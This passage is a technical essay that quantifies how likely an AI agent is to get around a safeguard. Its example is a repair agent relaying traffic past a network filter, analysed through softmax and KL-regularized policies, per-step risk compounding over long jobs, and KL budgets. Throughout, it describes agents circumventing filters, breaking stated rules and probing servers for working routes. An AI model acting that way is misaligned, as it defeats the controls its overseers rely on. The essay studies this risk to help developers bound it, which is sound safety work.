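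Suppose the base policy relays once in a million steps and relaying gains two temperatures over debugging. The exponential factor for relaying is then 7.4 times that for debugging, and the agent relays about 7.4 times in a million steps. If 1,000 versions of the relay command split the same base probability equally, each has a base probability of one in a billion. Their average exponential factor is still 7.4 times that for debugging, so the total doesn't change. If each version instead had its own base probability of one in a million, the base probability of relaying would be one in a thousand and the total would be about 0.73%.

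The two policies treat split actions differently because one uses entropy and the other uses KL divergence. A plain softmax maximizes expected utility plus T times the entropy of its choices, where entropy measures how widely the choices are spread. When the agent divides its relaying among 1,000 versions, it gains up to ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, of entropy without doing anything new. The T ln N bonus for a large group of options comes from this gain. With KL divergence, the agent gains nothing from the extra versions, because the divergence depends on the ratio π(a)/π₀(a) and splitting an action divides both probabilities by the same number.

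Whether the base probability is really divided depends on how the base policy came about. Suppose the base policy spreads a one in a million chance of relaying evenly over ten ports, and the company then closes all of them except port 3. If the software deletes the nine closed options and rescales the rest, the base probability of relaying falls to about one in ten million. But a programmer who wanted to use port 8 and found it closed would try port 3, so a base policy that models programmers well would move the whole one in a million to port 3. This is the bus problem in reverse, and a company that assumed proportional rescaling would think relaying was ten times less likely than it is.

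None of this helps at temperatures near zero, where even a slight gain in utility outweighs the base policy. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that, in the limit, only the options with the highest utility remain, and the biases just break ties between them.

### What does raise the total

Because the averages are of exponentials, the best routes matter much more than typical ones. Suppose the one in a million is spread evenly over 1,000 routes, of which 999 gain two temperatures and one gains twelve. The one better route raises the average of the exponentials from 7.4 to 170, so the agent circumvents the filter 170 times in a million. If the permitted actions are all equally good, the odds of circumvention cannot exceed the base odds times exp(g/T), where g is the gain from the best route. Dividing the same total base probability among more routes can't take the odds past that limit.

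New knowledge can make circumvention much more likely even when the agent gains no new commands. The repair agent may read in a package's documentation that one particular route works on this server and stays open for hours. It could always have typed the same commands, but now it expects a larger gain from them, perhaps twelve temperatures instead of two. The base policy is also likely to change, because a programmer who has just read the instructions is more likely to follow them. If the base probability of that route rises from one in a billion to one in ten thousand, the odds that the agent takes it become about 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. Either change alone would have left the probability far lower.

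New tools and permissions act on the same two factors. Suppose the company gives the agent an administrator's password for the package server. If relaying previously had an expected loss of three temperatures, because most attempts would fail, and now has an expected gain of two, its odds are multiplied by 148 even with the same base policy. The base policy may also change, since people with administrator rights do things that people without them do not attempt. Adding a second button that does the same thing as the first changes very little, unless the designer also gives each button an equal base probability.

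A designer can also raise the total by spreading the base policy over unfamiliar actions, for instance to encourage exploration. Suppose a base policy relays once in a million steps, and the designer changes it so that on one step in a thousand it picks uniformly at random from a list of 10,100 commands, 10,000 of which get around the filter. Almost every random pick then gets around the filter, so the base probability rises from one in a million to nearly one in a thousand. At a gain of two temperatures, the agent circumvents the filter about 0.7% of the time. The number of actions matters again here, because the random part of the base policy gives each command on the list the same probability. A base policy learned by imitation may have a similar, unintended component if it spreads probability widely in situations with few training examples.

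### Tokens, tool calls and plans

So far, one command has counted as one action. But a language model produces a command token by token, the software around it usually registers a tool call, and the agent may have chosen a plan beforehand. For a plain softmax, the chance of circumvention depends on which of these counts as one action. The temperature is 1 and the gain is 0.1 throughout the table. In the third row, the agent first picks one of five tools, four for debugging and one that it can use only for relaying.

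| What the agent chooses between | Plain softmax: chance of relaying | KL-regularized policy with a base probability of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 debugging commands and 1 relay command | 1.1% | 1.1 in a million |
| 100 debugging commands and 1,000 versions of the relay command | 91.7% | 1.1 in a million |
| 4 debugging tools and 1 network tool | 21.6% | 1.1 in a million |
| A plan to debug and a plan to relay | 52.5% | 1.1 in a million |

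The right-hand column stays constant as long as the base probability of relaying is the same in total at every level. This holds for tokens too. Give each unfinished command the value

V = T ln Σ π₀(ending) exp(U/T)

where the sum runs over all the ways of finishing it. Then choose each token with its base probability times exp((V after − V before)/T). Over a whole command the intermediate values cancel, and what remains is the base probability of the command times exp(U/T), divided by Z. An agent that chooses token by token in this way therefore behaves exactly like one that chooses among finished commands. The same reasoning extends to plans if every action has a predictable result, but chance events along the way complicate it.

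Tokens are the worst unit for counting actions. Language models use a softmax over tokens, but its scores come mainly from learning which token tends to follow, so they are closer to logarithms of base probabilities than to utilities. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of twenty tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, and their number stays the same whether or not the company installs a filter. The probabilities of single tokens also don't show whether a whole command is rare. A command of twenty tokens, each with a probability of one half given the tokens before it, has a total probability of about one in a million.

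Tool calls are convenient to count because companies usually grant permissions at that level, but the count can mislead because tools differ so much in reach. A shell is one tool, but it lets the agent run any program on the machine. Ten tools that each look up one kind of record may add fewer ways around the filter than a shell alone. It is more useful to ask what a new tool lets the agent reach that it could not reach before.

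Counting a plan as one action comes closest to what people mean by a way around a safeguard. An agent that writes out a plan before acting mostly decides what to do while writing it. Once the plan includes relaying, the commands that carry it out are no longer improbable, even under the base policy, because they follow naturally from the plan. A base probability of one in a million per command may therefore be an average over many plans in which relaying never comes up and a few in which it is nearly certain.

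Plans can also be duplicates. Gul and colleagues extend their rule to choices made over time by treating the outcomes still possible after a choice as that choice's attributes. Two first moves that lead to the same outcome then overlap, as two buses do. If an outside connection gives the repair agent twenty ways to paste in the same fix, the sequence-counting policy from statistical physics counts all twenty, but they add nothing under the attribute rule. The attribute rule seems the better guide to how many different outcomes the agent could bring about.

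The argument from many actions therefore holds in two forms. It holds as it stands for an agent that samples by plain softmax from a fixed list, if that is the list the agent really uses. For an agent with a base policy, circumvention at a single step is likely only if the whole set of routes already has substantial base odds, or if some routes gain enough to overcome small base odds. To overcome base odds of one in a million, the average exponential over the routes would have to be a million times that of the permitted actions, which takes a gain of 13.8 times the temperature if the routes are equally good. A developer can estimate the base odds of the whole set without listing the routes, by running the base policy and recording how often it gets around the filter by any route.

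## A small chance at each of many steps

With a base probability of one in a million and a gain of two temperatures, the repair agent relays about 7.4 times in a million steps. That chance is small for a single step, but the repair job takes 1,000 steps, other jobs may take 10,000, and the agent needs to get past the filter only once.

### From one step to a whole episode

Let h₁, h₂ and so on be the per-step rates, which apply only as long as the agent has taken no circumventing action. The agent gets through step 1 without circumventing the filter with probability 1 − h₁. Of the episodes that are still clean, a fraction 1 − h₂ stay clean through step 2, and so on up to the last step, n. Multiplying the fractions gives the probability of a clean episode, so

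total probability = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for an agent that carries out one task after another. The formula looks like the rule for independent events, but it is exact even if the steps influence one another, because each step's rate is the chance of circumvention given that none has happened at earlier steps. Independence matters only when someone measures the rate at one step and uses it for all the others.

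Suppose for now that the chance of circumvention is the same at every step. If it is 1 in 10,000, the total chance is 9.5% over 1,000 steps and 63% over 10,000. Keeping the total at 1% over 10,000 steps would require a per-step chance of about one in a million. Chances also add up across the actions available at each step. If the agent has 100 circumventing actions at each step, each with a probability of one in ten million, the per-step chance is one in 100,000 and the total over 10,000 steps is again 9.5%.

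When the per-step rates are small, the total chance of circumvention is close to 1 − exp(−S), where S is the sum of those rates. If S is also small, the total is roughly S. Ten times as many steps then have about the same effect as a rate ten times as high, which would take an extra gain of 2.3 times the temperature. Working for 10,000 steps instead of one has about the same effect as an extra gain of 9.2 times the temperature, or as having 10,000 equally good routes at one step.

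The agent that relays 7.4 times in a million steps has a 0.7% chance of relaying at least once over 1,000 steps and a 7.1% chance over 10,000. The chance is much higher with a less careful base policy. With base odds of 999 to 1 against relaying, a temperature of 1 and a gain of 0.1, the chance of relaying is 0.11% at one step, but the chance of relaying at least once over the 1,000 steps of the repair job is 67%.

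The formula also gives the longest episode a company can allow. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses it to find how many steps a model can carry out before its chance of having made no mistakes drops below a chosen level s. That number is ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the chance of getting one step right. If the chance of circumvention is 1 in 10,000 per step, p is 0.9999, and the chance of at least one circumvention passes 1% after about 100 steps and 50% after about 6,900.

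The conditional rates are often unknown. It may be easier to estimate the *unconditional rate* at each step, which is the probability of a circumventing action there, averaged over what the agent might have done earlier. The sum of these rates over all steps is an upper bound on the total probability of circumvention, called the *union bound*. It holds however the steps depend on one another, because the sum counts every episode with a circumvention at least once. With a rate of 1 in 10,000 at each step, the bound is 10% over 1,000 steps, close to the 9.5% for a constant conditional rate. Over 10,000 steps the bound reaches 100% and no longer limits the total.

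Designers of safe control systems use the bound to calculate a limit on total risk from the risk of each part, or a limit for each part from a limit on the total. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on automated driving, starts from a guarantee for a short block of steps and adds up the chances of failure over successive blocks, so the total grows at most in proportion to time. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a limit on the total. To keep the probability of reaching any unsafe state below δ over T + 1 time steps, it is enough to keep the expected number of unsafe states below δ, which means an average probability below δ/(T + 1) per step. For a total of 1% over 10,000 steps, the limit per step is one in a million, almost the same as in the exact calculation.

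### When runs differ

Now suppose that 1 run in 100 has a 1% chance of circumvention at each step, perhaps because the agent has found a note explaining how to relay, and that the other 99 have no chance. The average chance at the first step is again 1 in 10,000. After 10,000 steps, the risky run will almost certainly have led to circumvention, so circumvention occurs in about 1% of runs instead of 63%.

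The product formula still holds here, but the per-step rates in it fall quickly, because each step without an event makes it more likely that the run is harmless. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), a paper on using a fixed number of attempts at a set of problems, gives the rule for updating the mix of cases. After n steps without an event, the weight of the cases with rate p is their initial weight times (1 − p)ⁿ, rescaled so that the weights add to one. After 500 such steps, the chance that the run is risky has dropped from 1% to about 0.007%, and the per-step rate is below one in a million.

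If each case has its own constant rate, averaging the rates and then compounding the average gives a total chance of violation that is too high, or at best correct. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about small models that guard a user's data and decide whether to carry out requests such as deleting a file. In one condition of the main experiment, the most affected model wrongly carried out the request on a restricted item in 53% of episodes. Ten independent tries at that rate would produce at least one violation more than 99.9% of the time. But when the same request was sent ten times, each in a fresh session, the most affected model carried it out at least once for only about three items in four, so some items must have had a much lower rate than others.

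Most real differences between runs are probably less extreme than 1% against zero. Suppose that each run draws its rate from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 in 10,000, so that most runs are below the mean and a few are far above it. The chance of a clean record after n steps is then 1/(1 + n/10,000). The chance of at least one circumvention is 50% over 10,000 steps and 91% over 100,000 steps, compared with 99.995% over 100,000 steps if every run had the mean rate. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves a general version for models that attempt problems repeatedly. On any one problem, the chance of not yet having succeeded falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over problems, that chance falls more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts, if and only if the distribution of success rates follows a power law near zero.

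When only a few runs are risky, a single run is much better protected than a company that starts many. If 1 run in 100 is risky, a company that starts a hundred independent runs has a 63% chance of at least one circumvention. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the queries most likely to trigger a behaviour to forecast how risk grows with the scale of a deployment. It suggests monitoring the highest such probability during deployment, since an average would hide it.

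Restarting the agent can also undo the protection. If the company splits the 10,000 steps into 100 fresh runs of 100 steps each, every run has a new 1% chance of being risky, and the total chance of circumvention rises from 1% to about 47%. This happens when a random early choice by the agent makes a run risky, because each restart gives the agent another chance to make that choice. If the cause is instead a note stored on the server, the agent finds the same note in every run, so restarting changes little.

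### One choice of plan or many

The constant-rate model assumes that the agent makes a fresh random choice at every step. But an agent that writes out a plan may do most of its choosing while writing it. If it picks a plan at random once, with a 1 in 10,000 chance that the plan involves relaying, and then follows it faithfully, the total chance of relaying is 1 in 10,000 however long the episode lasts.

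| How the chance arises | Total over 1,000 steps | Total over 10,000 steps | Total over 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step has a rate of 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| Each run draws its own rate, with an average of 1 in 10,000 (exponential distribution) | 9.1% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 run in 100 has a rate of 1%, the rest have none | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| One choice of plan, with a chance of 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

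Someone who observed only the first choice in many runs would find the same 1 in 10,000 in every row.

In practice, agents revise their plans. An agent that draws a new plan every 100 steps makes 100 draws in 10,000 steps, for a total chance of circumvention of about 1%. The relevant horizon is therefore the number of draws, which may be much smaller than the number of steps. That number can also vary with the task, since an agent that rethinks its approach each time a test fails will make more draws on a difficult bug than on an easy one.

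If we know only the unconditional rate at each step, the total chance of circumvention can be anywhere from the largest of the rates to their sum, capped at 100%. With a rate of 1 in 10,000 at each of 10,000 steps, the total is 0.01% if the same 1 run in 10,000 circumvents the filter at every step, and 100% if every run does so exactly once, at a step picked at random. The 63% for independent steps is therefore not a worst case. Dependence between steps lowers the total if circumventions are concentrated in a few runs, and raises it if they are spread more evenly across runs.

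The randomness may also come from training, before any run begins. If randomness in training determines whether a model is inclined to relay, all copies of the model share the same inclination. Suppose training has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a model that is inclined to relay. The chance that at least one of a thousand copies relays during a year of work is then hardly higher than the chance that a single copy does. But if one copy relays, the others probably will too.

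### Rates that fall

An agent's own rate may also change as it works. Suppose the rate at step t is 0.01/t², so it is 1% at the first step, 0.25% at the second and one in a million at the hundredth. The rates sum to 0.0164, and the chance of at least one circumvention never exceeds 1.64%, even if the episode never ends. If the rate is 0.01/t instead, the sum grows without limit, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, and the chance of at least one circumvention slowly approaches 100%.

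If no single rate equals 1, the total chance of a violation levels off below 100% when the per-step rates h₁, h₂, … have a finite sum, and approaches 100% when their sum is infinite. An infinite sum is enough because 1 − h is never more than exp(−h), so the probability of a clean record after n steps is at most exp(−(h₁ + … + hₙ)), which goes to zero as the sum grows without limit. Shen and colleagues prove a version for agents whose rate depends on their whole history. If the rate at step t is at least εₜ after every clean history, and the εₜ have an infinite sum, the agent will eventually violate the constraint with probability 1.

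A positive chance of violating the constraint at every step doesn't make an eventual violation certain. Shen and colleagues give the example of an agent whose chance of a violation is one half at the first step and halves at each step after that, with the steps independent. This agent has a 29% chance of never violating the constraint.

For an actual job, however, the size of the sum by the end of the job matters more than whether the sum would converge. If the chance at step t is 0.01/t, the total chance of circumvention is 9.3% after 10,000 steps, and it would take about 7 × 10²⁹ steps to reach 50%. A constant rate of one in a trillion also makes circumvention certain eventually, but it isn't worth worrying about.

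There is some evidence on whether agents' rates fall, but it concerns failing at tasks, not circumventing safeguards. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has measured how often agents complete tasks that take people different lengths of time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant chance of failing per minute of human working time fits these data about as well as METR's own curve. On that model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord also found that human success rates decline more slowly. People succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time at tasks of twelve hours, where a constant rate would imply less than 1%. He suggested that one possible reason is that the data mix people of different ability.

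In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis that AI agents fail at a constant rate, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a curve in which the accumulated rate grows as the task length to the power k, so a k below 1 means that the rate falls during the task. k was below 1 for every model, and mostly near 0.6. If circumvention followed the same pattern, with k at 0.6, a 9.5% chance of it over 1,000 steps would become 33% over 10,000 steps, instead of the 63% that a constant rate would give.

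But a mixture of constant rates also produces a falling curve. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that we can't tell from METR's curves whether the rate falls during a task or is constant but differs between tasks. It proposes a test that can, using repeated runs of the same task. If the rate is constant, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds, even if tasks differ in difficulty. If the rate falls during a task, the single run with the same chance of success is longer than two hours, and if the rate rises, it is shorter.

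None of the analyses of METR's data that Zhao counts as formal evidence clearly showed falling rates for any model. In the older of two data releases, the results pointed to rising rates for the five most capable models. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. None of the ten most capable models showed a clear rise on tasks that people had actually been timed on. The test assumes that a long task behaves like a short one that continues, and that runs of the same task are independent once its difficulty is fixed. If something in the shared computing setup made runs succeed or fail together, the test would tend to find rising rates where there were none.

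METR's data give little reason to expect an agent to become safer as a run goes on. If a company's records show that most circumventions happen early in runs, this may be because the agent circumvents early in a few risky runs and would never have done so at any point in the rest.

### Rates that rise

The product formula uses the rate of circumvention at each step given that none has happened yet, so what happens after the first circumvention doesn't affect the total chance of at least one. If an agent that has relayed once becomes ten times as likely to relay again, the expected number of circumventions rises but the total chance stays the same. The total chance does rise if the rate increases after something short of circumvention, such as an ordinary mistake or a failed attempt at the permitted route.

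Suppose the repair agent's chance of circumvention is one in a million per step while debugging is going well, and one in a thousand once it has run out of ideas. In half of all runs, it runs out of ideas at step 500. The chance of at least one circumvention over 1,000 steps is then about 20%. A tester who watched only the first 500 steps and assumed a constant rate would predict 0.1%.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Unfinished-Bench*, which gave 12 AI models office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule. When the rule was in an internal document, the models broke it in 32.2% of runs on average. The figure rose to 43.6% when the researchers told the agents to see the task through and reminded them to continue, up to six times, if they stopped early. In a sample of 178 violations that occurred only under this pressure, the most common route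 (52 cases) was to use an emergency option after the normal procedure had failed. Half of the added violations came before any reminder, so the reminders explain at most half of the increase, and an instruction at the start can raise the rate for the whole run.

Ordinary errors can lead to more errors. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total of numbers they looked up in a list, and planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and this happened with larger models too. Models that reason before answering were unaffected by earlier mistakes. These were arithmetic mistakes, so it is unclear how far the result extends to breaking rules.

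Even a correct decision can make later violations more likely. The 53% violation rate in the study by Tian and colleagues came from episodes in which the model had earlier carried out a request on a similar item, correctly, because somebody had lifted that item's restriction. When the earlier item was an ordinary one, the same model violated the restriction in only 5.5% of episodes. All 13 models tested showed an effect in the same direction, though in the least affected model it was a fraction of a percentage point. If the company opens the filter for one download, the repair agent may treat the next download as permitted too.

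Agents can also become more likely to break an instruction as the conversation moves away from it. Shen and colleagues gave agents a task with a safety rule, such as backing up a file before deleting it, and then resumed the task after about 6,000 tokens of unrelated conversation. GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule 12.4% of the time. The rate was 1.0% when the user repeated the rule, and also 1.0% when there was neither a reminder nor a long conversation. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), where agents move files that may be locked, no agent broke the rule before the first announced change to a lock. After that, agents that acted without reasoning broke it increasingly often, while the rate stayed low for those that reasoned first. A written instruction not to go around a network filter relies on the agent's memory in this way, though the filter itself does not.

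*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that agents' failure rates accelerated with the number of steps, and advises companies to plan for less reliability than a constant failure rate would suggest. The same advice seems prudent for circumvention when the agent can get stuck. The gain from circumvention may also grow with the number of steps remaining, which would raise the rate of circumvention from the first step on.

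However, one violation doesn't always lead to worse ones. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) reports two-turn conversations in which a user asked the agent to double-check its answer. Agents that had first complied with the rule stayed compliant 80–100% of the time, and those that had not frequently corrected themselves. With one model, GLM, compliance declined after the question and violations persisted. A neutral question from a colleague might therefore lower the repair agent's rate of circumvention, but it might raise another agent's.

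### Steps that offer no opportunity

At many steps of a long job, the agent has no use for a way around the safeguard or no means of finding one. For example, the filter doesn't get in the repair agent's way while it renames variables. If only 50 of 10,000 steps involve the network, and the chance of circumvention is 1 in 10,000 at each of those and zero elsewhere, the total chance is 0.5%, compared with 63% if every step carried that risk. Shen and colleagues therefore state their bound in terms of safety-critical opportunities and warn against using the number of dialogue turns instead.

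It is easy to correct twice for steps that offer no opportunity for circumvention. If a developer records one circumvention per 10,000 steps of ordinary work, that average already includes those steps. With 50 opportunities in every 10,000 steps, the rate per opportunity would be 2%, and the chance of at least one circumvention over 10,000 steps would be about 64%. The rate and the count it is applied to have to use the same unit, either steps or opportunities.

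The agent also influences how many opportunities it meets. In *Computation, Not Memory*, reasoning agents chose to move unlocked files more often, and locked ones less often, than agents that acted directly. A violation rate per attempted move therefore depends partly on which files an agent chooses to move. Likewise, a repair agent that keeps looking online for a solution will run into the filter far more often than one that reads the code. An agent may also run out of opportunities, for instance because it has finished the part of the job that needed the network, and further steps then add nothing to the total.

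### Attempts, successes and expected numbers

The totals above count only actions that work. Since many attempts to get past the filter fail, a company's logs may contain far more attempts than successes. Suppose the repair agent has an independent 0.1% chance of attempting to relay at each step, and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of working. Over 1,000 steps, the agent has a 63% chance of making at least one attempt and a 4.9% chance of getting past the filter at least once.

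The *expected number* of attempts is the average number per episode, counting repeats. It equals the sum of the unconditional attempt rates at each step, so by the union bound, the probability of at least one attempt can't exceed it, but can be far lower. In each row of the table, the episode has 10,000 steps and the expected number of attempts is 1. Each attempt again has an independent 5% chance of working, and the agent continues whether or not it works.

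| How attempts are distributed | At least one attempt | At least one success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run: 1 in 10,000 at each step | 63% | 4.9% | 0.05 |
| 1 run in 100: 1% at each step | 1% | 0.99% | 0.05 |
| 1 run in 10,000: an attempt at every step | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.05 |

A company that only counted attempts across many runs could not tell whether they were spread over many runs or concentrated in a few. If they are spread out, most runs with an attempt never succeed. But real agents may well concentrate their attempts, and then a run that starts trying will almost certainly succeed, because it makes about a hundred attempts or more.

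That last step assumes that the attempts succeed or fail independently. If relaying works on 5% of servers and never works on the others, repeated attempts on the same server are useless after the first, though trying different servers could still help. With repeated attempts on the same server, the chance of a success drops to 3.2% in the first row and 0.05% in the second.

Checking each command before it runs can also reduce successful violations without reducing attempts. Shen and colleagues tested an auditor that blocks commands that break a stored rule, or first carries out the missing safety step. With the auditor alone, the share of tasks that a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, completed while breaking a rule fell from 31.1% to 2.1%. The auditor doesn't make the model less inclined to propose such commands, so any remaining gap in the auditor could be exposed to as many attempts as before.

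Which number matters depends on the harm. It is the probability of at least one success if a single outside connection is enough to leak the company's code, and the expected number of attempts if an engineer has to spend an hour investigating each one. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar distinction in training. In one version, a run "survives" only as long as it contains no violations. In another, the chance of survival shrinks gradually as violations add up, so many minor violations can lower it as much as a serious one.

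Counts also depend on how long a violation lasts. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), which tests robots controlled by AI models, found that excessive force typically lasted one to four control steps, while an object that a robot had knocked out of place typically stayed there for more than 40. If the repair agent opens an outside connection at step 10 and leaves it open, a log that records a violation at every step with an open connection will show about 990 violations from one command.

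## How long horizons raise the gain from circumvention and loosen KL limits

In the calculations so far, a longer job gave the repair agent more chances to relay but didn't change the gain from relaying. If an outside connection makes every later step slightly easier, a longer job also increases that gain.

### Small gains at every remaining step

The softmax formula works for whole *trajectories*, meaning complete sequences of actions, just as it does for single actions. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the KL-regularized policy at this level:

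π(trajectory) = π₀(trajectory) exp(R/T) / Z

Here R is the *return*, the total utility that the agent collects over the episode. Because the return is a sum in the exponent, gains at different steps multiply the odds. If relaying gains g at each of L remaining steps, then

odds of relaying = base odds × exp(L × g / T)

Suppose the base policy opens an outside connection at the start of one job in a million, the connection gains 0.01 at every later step, and the temperature is 1.

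| Steps remaining | Total gain | Probability of relaying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 in a million |
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 in a million |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.2% |
| 1,400 | 14 | 55% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 99.8% |

Here, going from 1,000 remaining steps to 2,000 multiplies the odds of circumvention by another 22,000. If the per-step rate were constant, doubling the number of steps would at most double the total probability.

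The two effects of length also combine. Suppose the base policy has a one in a million chance of opening the connection at each step, and the agent keeps it open from then on. Over 1,000 steps, the base policy would open a connection in 0.1% of jobs. The KL-regularized agent does so in 69% of them, mostly early, because an early connection has more steps left in which to increase the reward. Its per-step rate falls from about 0.7% at the first step to about 0.014% halfway through. Someone reading the company's logs might think the agent settles down as it works, but the rate falls only because less time is left. Short tests would be even more misleading. In jobs of 100 steps, the same agent opens a connection 0.017% of the time, so a tester who assumed a constant rate would predict 0.17% for 1,000 steps instead of 69%.

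All this assumes that the benefit recurs. A copied fix helps once, so its value doesn't grow with the horizon, whereas extra computing power or freedom from a monitor that keeps interrupting could help at every step. Recurring drawbacks also accumulate. If the risk of discovery outweighed the benefit of an open connection by 0.01 per step, 1,000 remaining steps would divide the base odds by 22,000.

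### Future value in soft Q-learning

An agent can reach the same policy without comparing whole trajectories. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017) developed soft Q-learning, in which each action has a *soft Q-value* equal to the immediate reward plus the soft value of the next situation. The soft value of a situation is the log-sum-exp of its soft Q-values, so it accounts for the agent also choosing softly later.

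That method rewards entropy, which *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes is equivalent to KL regularization toward a base policy that gives every action the same probability. For other base policies, the base probabilities weight the terms of the sum. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) gives the version for episodes of fixed length, which sets the value after the last step to zero and calculates earlier values backward from there. If the repair agent can open the connection only now, the same command, with the same immediate effect, is worth an extra 0.01 with one step to go and an extra 10 with 1,000 to go.

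According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists derived the formula in the 2000s, and researchers who fine-tune language models later largely rediscovered it.

The trajectory formula and soft Q-learning agree exactly for a language model writing text, as *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) notes, but they disagree when the result of an action depends on luck. Suppose the relay works 5% of the time and brings a total gain of 10 when it does. The trajectory formula averages the exponentials of the gain and multiplies the odds of relaying by about 1,100, as if the agent could choose to be lucky. A soft Q-value averages the gain first, to 0.5, and multiplies the odds by only 1.65. If the agent can first probe a server to find out whether the relay works there, the odds rise by a factor of 22,000 on the servers where it does. A harmless-looking probe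 can therefore matter more than the length of the job.

A designer can limit the effect of length by *discounting*, which multiplies the utility collected t steps from now by γᵗ, with γ below 1. A gain of g per step is then worth at most g/(1 − γ) in total, no matter how long the job is. With γ at 0.99, the gain of 0.01 per step adds up to no more than 1, and the probability of relaying stays at or below 2.7 in a million. The limit on that probability rises to 2.2% with γ at 0.999 and to 99.8% at 0.9995. But an agent with γ at 0.99 gives a consequence 500 steps away less than 1% of its full weight, so a bug that surfaces late in the job, or late discovery of the relay, would hardly affect its choices.

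Averaging the reward over the steps also works, but only if the designer keeps the KL penalty on total divergence. The gain from the connection then stays at 0.01 for a job of any length. If the designer averages the penalty too, the length cancels and the policy is the same as with no averaging. Averaging only the reward has the same effect as raising the temperature in proportion to the length of the job, so the agent has equally little reason to depart from the base policy to debug better.

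Developers often reward only the final result. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training language models to reason, gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for any other, so circumvention can gain at most 2, however many steps it takes. A longer horizon then raises the gain only if it makes the honest route less likely to succeed. Whether a gain of 2 is small still depends on the temperature.

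### The price of an unlikely event

A developer may prefer to cap the divergence directly. How much a cap allows over a long episode follows from the *chain rule*, which *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) states for sequences of tokens. In terms of steps it reads

KL of the episode = expected sum of the per-step KL divergences

The rule holds because a trajectory's probability is a product over its steps, so the log of the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies is a sum over those steps. The expectation is taken over the situations the agent itself reaches, so a difference between the policies in a situation it never reaches adds nothing to the KL divergence.

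The total is therefore at most the number of steps times the largest per-step divergence, as *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. This bound can be far higher than the actual total. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), which compares language models before and after further training, notes that among tokens whose divergence is below a threshold, the average divergence is typically far smaller than the threshold. But those models were already close to each other, whereas an agent that benefits from diverging as far as the limit allows has a reason to do so.

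If an event has probability q under the base policy, a policy that makes it certain must diverge from the base policy by at least ln(1/q) nats of KL. The policy that reaches this minimum behaves as the base policy does in episodes where the event happens. Each of those trajectories becomes 1/q times as likely, so the log of the ratio is ln(1/q) for all of them. For a one in a million event, the minimum is 13.8 nats, which a limit of 0.01 nats per step allows after about 1,400 steps.

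Whether the agent can use the allowance for relaying depends on how the route is spread over the steps. At one extreme, the route has about 1,375 steps, and the base policy makes the necessary choice 99% of the time at each one. The agent makes that choice every time, which adds 0.01 nats of KL divergence per step. No single step looks odd, but the base policy would complete the whole route only once in a million runs.

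At the other extreme, relaying takes one command with a base probability of one in a million at each step. Under a per-step cap, the agent can't carry unused KL over to later steps, and a cap of 0.01 nats lets it raise the probability of that command to only about 0.16%. But this is nearly 1,600 times the base rate, and over 1,000 steps the chance of issuing the command at least once reaches 79%.

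### From a budget to a probability

To find out what a KL budget guarantees, sort all episodes into those with circumvention and those without. Sorting can only discard differences between two policies, so the divergence between the two yes-or-no distributions is no larger than the divergence between the episodes. With p as the agent's total probability, q as the base policy's, and B as the budget,

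p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ B

The terms p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) together are never below −ln 2, and the remaining term with 1 − q is never negative. Dropping it and rearranging, as *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) does, gives

p ≤ (B + ln 2) / ln(1/q)

The table sets this bound beside the largest probability that the budget really allows, which comes from solving the first inequality numerically.

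| Base probability for the episode | 1 nat: bound | 1 nat: actual maximum | 10 nats: bound | 10 nats: actual maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 8.2% | 5.9% | 52% | 52% |
| 1 in a million | 12.3% | 9.5% | 77% | 76% |
| 1 in a thousand | 24.5% | 22% | none | 100% |
| 1 in a hundred | 36.8% | 36% | none | 100% |

A KL budget of 10 nats over an episode of 1,000 steps averages only 0.01 nats per step, but it allows the agent a more than 75% chance of doing something that the base policy does once in a million episodes. If the base policy did it once in a billion episodes instead, the agent's maximum probability would still be about 50%, because the limit depends on the logarithm of the base probability. Keeping the agent's probability to 1% when the base probability is one in a million would require a budget of about 0.08 nats. The simple bound can't be used to choose a budget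 this small, because it gives 5% even when the budget is zero.

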